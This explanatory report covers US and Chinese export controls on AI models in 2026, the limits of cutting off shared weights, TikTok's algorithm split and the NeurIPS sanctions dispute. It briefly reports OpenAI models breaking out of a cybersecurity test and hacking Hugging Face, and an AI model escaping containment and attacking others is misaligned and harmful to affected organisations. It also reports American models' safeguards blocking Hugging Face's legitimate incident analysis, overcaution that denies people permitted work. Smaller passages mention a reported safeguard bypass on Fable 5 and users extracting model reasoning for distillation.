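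The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require licences for items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. But the department applied the order to people of every foreign nationality and did not explain which military intelligence uses it had in mind.

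The order also affected users outside China. A bank in London lost access to Fable 5 on the same terms as a laboratory in Beijing, and a bank in Chicago lost it too once Anthropic switched the model off. Chinese companies probably lost the least, because Anthropic already refused to serve them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

The government was worried about hacking. Mayer Brown, drawing on press reports, says an American company had warned senior officials about a way around Fable's safeguards that might help someone find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any safeguards being bypassed. The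 Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government had singled the company out.

The Commerce Department eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let a group of "trusted partners", mostly organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fortune (2026) noted that Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with new safeguards. A week later, Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5 only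 to selected American organisations.

The administration also got a similar result without issuing an order. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI called this a short-term step. An American company that depends on government goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse, and outsiders have no legal document to challenge.

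### Is answering a prompt an export?

The order depended on treating a model's answer to a foreigner as an export, and lawyers disputed this from the start. Under the export regulations, a company exports an item when it sends the item abroad, and makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under this rule, an engineer in California who gives secret chip designs to a foreign colleague has exported them to the colleague's home country.

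Fable 5's users receive only text, not the model's weights, source code or architecture. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the model. The department's record supports this view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

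The government's best reply is that if a Chinese lab can copy a model's abilities from its answers, a technique called distillation, then API access may give away much of what the weights contain. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software, which companies usually sell as object code that computers can run but people cannot easily read. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it, slowly and imperfectly, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports.

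How well the analogy fits depends partly on how quickly and how fully distillation can copy a model's abilities. If it is slow and loses most of the original's ability, the analogy holds. If it explains as much of China's progress as the House committees believe, the policy case for controlling access is much stronger, but that doesn't give the Commerce Department a legal power that Congress withheld. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the department did not already have that power.

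Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested a narrower theory, under which a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something the regulations already cover. The user would then have received the controlled information directly, so there would be no need to argue about the weights. But the letter covered two whole models and did not specify which answers were dangerous or which controlled items they would help someone build.

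Legion LegalTech's lawsuit might have settled whether Commerce had the authority to issue the order, but the department withdrew it a week after the company sued, before any court had ruled. Commerce has not publicly accepted that it lacked the authority. Any American company that sells AI over the internet could receive a similar letter, and its foreign customers now know that they could lose access to a model overnight.

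### Bans on Chinese models that the administration dropped

The Trump administration has considered several restrictions on Americans' use of Chinese models but so far has not adopted a general ban. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026, describes four proposals from inside the government. Its sources are anonymous, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department commented.

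- Commerce considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List in 2025.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about threats from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
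- Commerce circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025 that would have used its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who worried that regulation would slow American innovation blocked all four. One of Axios' sources thought an Entity List designation would in effect cut off American access, but it might not have, since Zhipu's listing has not stopped Americans from downloading its models. The liability rule would have affected ordinary businesses more, since few would accept unlimited responsibility for a model whose training data they could not inspect.

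The idea returned in July 2026 after Moonshot released a new Kimi model that came close to the best American ones. By then Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had opposed such rules, had left. David Sacks, an outside adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. One person familiar with the discussions expected slower pressure instead of a ban, through government purchasing rules, threats of listing and public criticism of American companies that use Chinese models. That forecast has held up fairly well. In November the two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work, a much narrower step than barring them from the American market.

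On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added two of the developers, Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of companies that it believes support the Chinese military, according to *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a briefing from CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organisation. The listing limits the Pentagon's contracting and damages a company's reputation, but it does not stop other Americans from using Qwen. Two weeks later China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, mostly in defence, drones and rare earths. It also barred its government from buying products made by 46 American companies, many of them defence firms.

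### China keeps its engineers and start-ups closer to home

China has for years restricted the technology that enters and leaves the country. In 2023 it limited access to Hugging Face, according to the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. It already had a catalogue of technologies that companies could not freely export. In 2026 the government tightened its control over what leaves the country, starting with companies and people.

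Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. In early June new rules tightened control over overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. Chinese founders can therefore no longer assume that moving a company's headquarters abroad will free it from Chinese government control.

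Beijing had limited foreign travel by some people for years, and by late May 2026 it also required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) attributed this to people familiar with the matter. The government has not published a rule, so outsiders cannot tell how many researchers it affects or how often officials refuse. A researcher who cannot travel can still post a paper online, but cannot meet colleagues at a conference abroad or take a job in California.

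In June and early July, the commerce ministry met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, some of them unreleased. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three anonymous sources, gives the fullest account. Officials discussed limiting both closed and open models, treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* also reports a proposal to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese companies' designs. That would have hurt China's own chip designers, who have few good factories at home.

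Two of the Reuters sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. A group of Chinese legal experts had already suggested in May that developers should only have to file a simple notice for basic open-source tools, while the most sensitive frontier models should stay in China.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

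The ministry's eventual proposal was milder than the July talks had suggested. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. The catalogue has a prohibited list of technologies that nobody may export and a restricted list of those that companies may export with government approval, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the 2023 version.

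The catalogue already covered some AI, including software that recommends content to individual users, the type of algorithm that TikTok depends on, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The 2026 draft would add 40 technologies, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

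Chinese law sorts sensitive data into "core data", which bears most directly on national security, and a broader class of "important data". The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on core data. It would also prohibit exports of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of AI that writes and alters malicious code on its own. Models of any size trained on important data would need an export licence, as would AI tools that help people find software vulnerabilities.

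For large models in general, the draft sets three thresholds, and a model that meets any one of them would be restricted. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, takes them from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV:

- training that used more than 10²⁶ operations
- more than 2 trillion parameters
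- capability among the top ten models in the world

Chan pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit. The training threshold is higher than anything Luong found for China in 2025, when Qwen3-Max used roughly a seventh of that computing power. The capability test could matter most in the long run, because it rises as the best models improve. A model that reached the top ten with little computing power would still need a licence, though much would depend on whose ranking the ministry used.

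The exemptions are wide. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), excluded any technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A developer would need a licence to publish the weights of a new restricted model, but the licence would be automatic. The ministry's spokesperson described the process as close to "file and export at once" in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A carried by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. Automatic licences would also cover Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources.

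Suppose an American bank wanted to use a restricted Alibaba model. Alibaba would need no licence to offer it through an API, a website, an app or a small version running on a phone. If Alibaba installed the model in its own overseas cloud, it could get an automatic licence. If it installed the model on the bank's servers, it would need an ordinary export licence, because a foreign company would then hold the weights.

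China's draft and the American order on Fable 5 therefore cover different channels. Commerce treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export but had no general rule on sending weights abroad. The Chinese ministry treats the transfer of weights as an export and does not cover internet use. Each government targeted the channel its own developers rely on most, since American labs mostly sell access and Chinese labs mostly distribute weights.

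China's choice also suits its companies, which can go on selling cheap services to foreigners and keep a record of what they ask. Foreign researchers could still test a restricted model through its API, but they would learn less than from a copy they could inspect and retrain. For now the automatic licences should keep most new weights public. But a developer would have to apply before each restricted release, and the ministry could later slow or refuse approval.

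The draft's one immediate effect is to require companies to register with the ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. This duty runs from 16 October until the final catalogue takes effect, and it also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. It covers selling ownership of a technology to someone abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of its owner to a foreigner. The ministry can add cases by notice. Companies must report who will receive the technology, what it is for and roughly what it is worth, and they must decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them.

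On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company had responded to Reuters by the time Stan wrote. Foreigners were already using both companies' models, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that the news concerned the transfer and licensing of the underlying technology. The ministry's notice requires companies to register but does not mention approval. Either officials already treat registration as a form of permission, or Yuyuan Tantian overstated what was only a filing. The announcement came within a week of the draft and was probably meant to reassure developers and their foreign customers that business would continue.

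The public consultation closed on 15 November. There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December 2026, so the thresholds and licences remain proposals, while the registration duty stays in force. The wait is not unusual, as an earlier revision took about a year from the ministries' draft in December 2022 to completion in December 2023.

### What each side allows in December 2026

| | From the United States to China | From China to the United States |
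|---|---|---|
| Barred | The most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines; private investment in Chinese developers of large models; chatbots and API access from OpenAI and Anthropic (the companies' own policy) | Meta's purchase of Manus; DeepSeek's app on many government devices. *If the draft becomes final:* models trained on core data, agents for defence and core government work, AI that writes malicious code |
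| Needs permission or registration | Some less advanced AI chips; controlled items for companies on the Entity List | Foreign travel by leading AI staff; transfer or licensing of the 23 listed AI technologies (registration now). *If the draft becomes final:* export licences for the restricted ones, automatic for open releases |
| Open | American open-weight models; published papers and code | Weights that developers have already published; published papers and code; Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps |

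## Can models, algorithms and software platforms be cut off once they are shared?

A government can cut off a service far more easily than it can recall copies people have already downloaded. If a model runs only on one company's servers, an order to that company can end everyone's use within hours. Once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may hold the same files, and no single order reaches them all. Apps and code repositories are harder to cut off than a hosted model but easier than published weights.

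| What people share | Who can switch it off | What stops at once | What keeps working | Ways round the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model served by API | The company that runs it | New requests from blocked users | Saved answers, and models trained on them | Resellers, proxy accounts |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody but the holder of each copy | New downloads from sites that comply | Existing copies and anything built from them | Mirrors, file sharing, renamed versions |
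| Recommendation algorithm in an app | The app's owner and its server hosts; app stores in part | The feed, if the servers stop; new installations, if only the stores act | Very little without the servers | Virtual private networks (VPNs), with mixed success |
| Code or model repository | The site's owner, or a government that filters the network | Automatic downloads, shared editing, discussion | Copies on developers' own machines | Mirrors, VPNs, domestic sites |

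### A model on its owner's servers

A model's owner can cut off API access, but not precisely. The owner sees an account, a payment method and an internet address, none of which proves a customer's nationality. Anthropic therefore responded to the June 2026 order by switching both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

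The owner also has to keep finding the resellers and false accounts through which blocked customers regain access. By October 2026 Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts that it linked to large-scale copying of its models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article. The company also reduced suspicious accounts' quotas and stopped users from editing conversation histories, which some had done to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic reported that these measures cut the reasoning text that copiers could extract by 90 to 99%. The measures cost it revenue and risked disrupting legitimate customers. It asked other American providers to adopt similar defences, because copiers would otherwise move to the service with the weakest ones.

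### Weights on other people's computers

Developers keep little control over a model's weights once they share them. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta got GitHub to remove a tool for downloading them, but copies kept circulating.

A more recent case involves Zhipu, which was already on the Entity List. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, without needing Zhipu's permission, and worked through more than 17,000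 recorded events in hours.

A ban would still have some effect, because running the largest models is much harder than copying them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory in a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Most companies would rather rent such a model from a cloud provider. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that people who wanted an outlawed model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could cover. The argument is persuasive for K3 but much weaker for small models that run on a laptop, because anyone can pass those on without a platform.

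### An insurer whose supplier is put on the Entity List

Suppose an insurer in Ohio downloads a DeepSeek model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own claims records and runs the result on its own servers. Suppose the Commerce Department then adds DeepSeek to the Entity List. This could easily happen. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that a government committee approved the listing in 2025, but the Trump administration held it back.

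**The existing copy** keeps working, and the insurer may keep using it. The list restricts what people supply to DeepSeek, and the insurer supplies nothing by running the file on its own computers. DeepSeek released its R1 weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them and has no provision for taking them back.

Updates are also available, since downloading a new version from DeepSeek exports nothing to the company. The rule that added Zhipu to the Entity List requires licences for exports, re-exports and transfers, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities*. Americans still download Zhipu's models. Some commentators nonetheless read the list more broadly, as in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com.

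The insurer would have to be careful about what it sent back to DeepSeek. Its engineers might be exporting technology to a listed company if they emailed an unpublished software fix, but export rules would generally not apply if they posted the same fix publicly. Commerce usually refuses licences to supply listed companies, so DeepSeek would also have more trouble getting American chips, which could mean fewer updates in the long run.

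**Cloud hosting** leaves more room for legal dispute. If the insurer moves its model to an American cloud, the cloud company serves an American customer and again supplies nothing to DeepSeek. But in May 2025, Commerce warned of the possible consequences of letting American AI chips be used to train and run Chinese models, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Read broadly, that could include an American insurer's copy. The detailed policy statement Commerce issued with the warning was narrower, and concerned computing that helps companies based in China train models for weapons or military intelligence. A cautious cloud company might still stop hosting the model.

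**Derived models** are outside the list too, because it names organisations and the fine-tuned model belongs to the insurer. But two bills that CTB with Zhou Zhou describe could restrict sales to the government of software built on that model. H.R. 10670, introduced in October 2026, would bar federal agencies from buying software that relies on certain Chinese models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models "substantially derived" from those of ten Chinese developers by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation.

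Lawyers could dispute what "substantially" means. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made some of its smaller R1 models by further training Llama, an American model from Meta. The Senate's wording would probably cover those R1 models.

### Could Congress ban the copies themselves?

Congress would need a different kind of law to make the insurer delete its model. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, outlined one in June 2026. *The ICTS Supply Chain Security Act* (2026) would let Commerce ban Americans from buying, installing or using information technology that a Chinese-controlled company built or supplied, if Commerce found a security risk. The power would apply to deals made before the law passed. Individuals who broke a ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

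The outline exempts open-source software meant for public use, and defines it as software whose complete "human-readable source code" is available. Open-weight models fit this definition badly, because the code that runs them is usually public and readable but the weights aren't readable in any ordinary sense. A startup would say the exemption protects its copy of Qwen, and Commerce could answer that Qwen was never open source.

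The US Constitution also complicates a cutoff. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether model weights deserve similar protection. Vagle (2026) calls the question unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

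Inspectors would then have to find the banned models. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its parent, so an expert with both files can often tell that they are related. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared weights in this way and claimed that a Huawei model came from Qwen, which Huawei denied. The group could make the comparison only because both models' weights were public. An inspector who can see only the answers of a company's chatbot has much less evidence of which model it uses.

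### How TikTok's algorithm was divided

TikTok is the main precedent for separating an algorithm from the company that made it, and the process took more than five years. TikTok's recommendation system, which chooses each user's next video, consists of code, learned parameters and a constant flow of new data about what people watch and skip. Nearly all of it runs on TikTok's servers rather than on users' phones, and a copy would soon be out of date without new data.

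In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted part of its export catalogue. ByteDance now needed Beijing's approval to sell the algorithm to an American buyer, so China could block the sale Trump had ordered. The catalogue leaves the process for reviewing such requests to other laws, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*.

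The sale stalled, and ByteDance offered instead to keep TikTok but store American users' data with Oracle, an American cloud company, and let Oracle inspect the code. This did not satisfy the Biden administration. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update an app under a foreign adversary's control, as Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture* explains. App stores and hosting companies that kept supporting TikTok risked fines of up to $5,000 per user. ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok, but only if the sale ended any cooperation with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm.

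The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. TikTok shut down for American users the following evening. VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, often did not help, because TikTok also seemed to check where people had registered their accounts. The service returned within a day, after Trump promised not to enforce the law immediately. Existing users could watch videos again, but new users could not install the app until mid-February, when Apple and Google returned it to their stores.

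Trump postponed enforcement several times, the last time to 23 January 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). The day before that deadline, TikTok announced a joint venture that both governments had approved, as So (2026) reported in *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations*. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture handles data security and content moderation, while TikTok's existing American companies keep the advertising and shopping business.

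The research firm Trivium China (2026) thought the announcement left unclear who owned the algorithm. But TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, had told staff in December that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee. The venture will retrain the system on American users' data inside Oracle's cloud. Its engineers will therefore start with ByteDance's design, and the parameters will gradually diverge from those used elsewhere. Dynamoi (2026), a music marketing site, calls this a "technical fork" because songs trending in Manila or São Paulo used to feed into one global system.

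Critics doubt that this is a real separation. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, calls the operational break partial and notes that TikTok had already been retraining its software on American data. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, finds the result very similar to what ByteDance had proposed years earlier. A paid licence for the algorithm also seems hard to reconcile with a law against cooperating on it, but the law lets the president decide whether the deal complies, and Trump approved the plan in September 2025.

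The Americans gained control of the servers and the training, which would let them notice and remove manipulation if they looked for it. Without an independent algorithm, though, they may have to go back to ByteDance for a better one. Even this partial separation was possible only because a single company ran the whole system and wanted to stay in the American market. Nobody could negotiate a similar deal over Qwen, because there is no central service for a new owner to take over.

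### Reaching GitHub and Hugging Face from China

Developers use GitHub with a program called Git, which gives everyone who "clones" a project a full copy of its files and their history. If GitHub were cut off in China, Chinese companies would still have the code they had cloned, but they would lose the shared place where people report bugs and combine their changes. Many would also be unable to build their software properly, because build systems often download components from GitHub automatically.

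Either government, or GitHub itself, could cut off China's access to GitHub. China blocked the site for a few days in January 2013, then restored access after protests from developers, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of Microsoft's Beijing lab. Because GitHub encrypts its traffic, Chinese censors cannot easily block individual pages, and blocking the whole site would hurt China's software industry. The site remains available in China, though it is often slow. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with U.S. sanctions. Users there lost access to private projects and paid services but could still reach public code. In April 2025 GitHub briefly shut out many visitors from China who had not logged in, and blamed a configuration error.

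Hugging Face has been much harder to reach from mainland China since 2023. Chinese developers use VPNs or a volunteer-run mirror site that passes on its files. Changing one setting makes their usual software download models from the mirror. The mirror would receive nothing new if Hugging Face blocked it.

China has its own sites for sharing code and AI models. Gitee, which OSChina started in 2013, hosts code, including copies of many popular GitHub projects. The industry ministry chose it in 2020 to help build a national open-source platform. In May 2022 Gitee hid public projects until staff had reviewed them, an unpleasant surprise for developers who had moved there to avoid foreign disruption. Alibaba launched ModelScope for AI models in 2022, and most large Chinese developers publish both there and on Hugging Face.

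A complete break would therefore leave Chinese developers with most of the files they use now, but replacing the foreign contributors would take far longer than replacing the missing files. American users could no longer get Chinese models from Hugging Face, but they could download them from ModelScope unless the US government blocked that too. GitHub has an interest in avoiding such a break. In July 2026 it signed an industry letter against early restrictions on open models, ComplexDiscovery reported.

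### What a ban on Chinese models would remove

An American ban would first end the most visible uses. Cloud companies would stop offering Chinese models, Hugging Face would stop offering new ones to Americans, and large companies would switch suppliers at their lawyers' insistence. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash already plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese models for routine analysis, so it would know what to replace. Small companies are harder to check. Fortune found in July that few firms of any size have said publicly that they use Chinese models, and a ban would give others that do a strong reason to stay quiet.

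Surviving copies would lose value over time. The best open models improve every few months, so a company still running a 2026 model in 2028 would be well behind its competitors. The old model might be good enough for years for simple tasks such as sorting customers' emails. Most of a ban's effect would therefore come from cutting off new versions, and it would take a year or two to show. Meanwhile, the models would keep spreading in other countries.

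American startups told the administration in July 2026 that a ban on Chinese open-weight AI would be very costly for them. Days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group, wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Nearly 200 companies backed the appeal, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). The letter called a ban a "tax on intelligence" that would raise startups' costs while foreign competitors kept access to every model, according to the Atlantic Council. It asked for targeted safeguards instead. Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the group, expected hundreds of companies to go out of business at once and the survivors to pay Anthropic, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, which was relaying a Politico report.

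The signatories had money at stake. Axios reported that the association's largest funders include the software company Replit and Y Combinator, which invests in startups. Their main evidence was a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. That figure includes founders using American open-weight models, which a ban on Chinese models would not affect.

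Going by list prices, a cutoff would cost startups money, but probably less than Doshi feared. A startup that generates 10 billion tokens of output a month would pay $44,000 for GLM-5.2 and $500,000 for Claude Fable 5. Few startups would have to pay the higher price, because they could switch to a cheaper American model. More of these are becoming available. In October 2026, the American startup Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Switching would still take engineering time, and some products would get worse.

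Anthropic opposed a ban, although the startups expected it to profit most from one. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company preferred targeted controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse. Such controls could still restrict the most capable Chinese models, which compete most directly with Anthropic's own.

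## Why does one restriction lead to another?

Some restrictions are retaliation for earlier ones. Others come from cautious lawyers, or from domestic politics that would have produced them anyway. Two recent disputes, one over a scientific conference and one over rare earths, help distinguish these causes.

### The NeurIPS handbook of March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is the largest of the three main machine learning conferences. A foundation in San Diego runs it, so it must obey American sanctions law. It also depends heavily on Chinese researchers. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts 12,046 author entries from China in 2025 and 9,058 from the United States.

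In its handbook for the 2026 conference, published on 23 March 2026, the NeurIPS foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). NeurIPS had previously excluded only organisations on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, with which Americans may do almost no business. The new handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that also covers several other lists, including one that names Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not buy, among them Huawei, SenseTime and the chipmaker SMIC. That ban restricts investment, not peer review.

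The China Computer Federation (CCF), the main professional society for Chinese computer scientists, responded on Wednesday by asking researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it unless the rule changed. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, as The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reported. Two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent turned down senior roles at the conference.

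On Thursday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. Some researchers elsewhere also objected. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to any listed institution, refused to review papers that year.

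On Friday 27 March, CAST went further and stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. It said it would instead fund trips to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese academics. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS soon dropped the new rule and returned to the SDN list. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and accepted that the search tool covered far more than the law required. The eligibility section in a later version of the handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) is a single line referring readers to State Department guidelines.

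The rule lasted four days, but part of the Chinese response continued after it ended. The Wire China found in April that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements in its assessments of scientists' work, which can affect promotions and grants. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years said many colleagues would not submit because they feared doing so would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive.

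The conference was still not open to everyone after it returned to the old rule. The SDN list includes about 873 Chinese entities (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

### Did Chinese authors stay away in December?

Nobody seems to have published a count of Chinese authors at NeurIPS 2026, which opened in Sydney on 6 December with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. The main track grew by about half, from 5,290 papers in 2025 (Xiamen University, *NeurIPS 2025 showcases cutting-edge AI research*, 2025) to 7,896 in 2026 (Sokolov and Kogan, *NeurIPS 2026*, 2026). That growth would be unlikely if Chinese researchers, the largest national group, had stayed away, but it could easily conceal the loss of a few hundred Chinese papers.

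Scientists from mainland China also had prominent roles at NeurIPS 2026. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, was one of six invited speakers in Sydney. According to the Chinese news article *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (网易, 2026), he was the first serving scholar from a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (网易, 2026) reported that a paper from the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California was a runner-up for the best paper award.

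Chinese researchers submitted more papers than anyone else to IJCAI 2026, even though the CCF had downgraded the older AI conference in its rankings. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese report on the event by 雷峰网, found that visa problems kept many of them from attending. Chinese researchers evidently don't always follow their professional bodies when a publication is valuable enough.

### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

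The CCF had had a very similar dispute before. The IEEE, a New York-based professional body for engineers, publishes many of the leading journals in computing and electronics. In late May 2019, about two weeks after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, though they could still submit their own. Within days, the CCF suspended its cooperation with the IEEE's communications society.

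The IEEE then asked the Commerce Department whether export controls applied to peer review. The department's answer allowed the IEEE to lift the limits on 2 June, less than a week after they became public.

A similar case had already affected the IEEE's journals. The Treasury had ruled that American journals needed the government's permission to edit papers by authors in embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. It reversed the ruling in 2004, The Transmitter notes. The law on scientific publishing has therefore been fairly permissive for two decades, but scientific bodies have twice applied it more strictly than they had to.

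Organisations are cautious because American sanctions law can penalise them even for an honest mistake. A conference that excludes too many people loses some papers and goodwill but breaks no law, and its lawyers' job is to limit legal risk. Individuals make the same calculation. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," an American computer science professor told The Wire China. The Chinese researchers who avoided NeurIPS after the apology were also playing safe, but they were worried about the Chinese authorities.

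Asking the regulator first would have taken very little effort in either dispute. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, complained that NeurIPS never explained whether it had asked the Treasury for exemptions.

### Rare earths and the affiliates rule in autumn 2025

In the NeurIPS and IEEE disputes, a scientific body misread the law and imposed the restriction. Six months before the NeurIPS handbook, the American and Chinese governments had deliberately restricted each other's companies.

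The Commerce Department issued its affiliates rule on 29 September 2025. Until then, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could usually buy American goods if it was not itself listed. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. This closed an obvious loophole, and the Treasury had long applied a 50% test in its own sanctions. The rule also affected thousands of Chinese companies at once.

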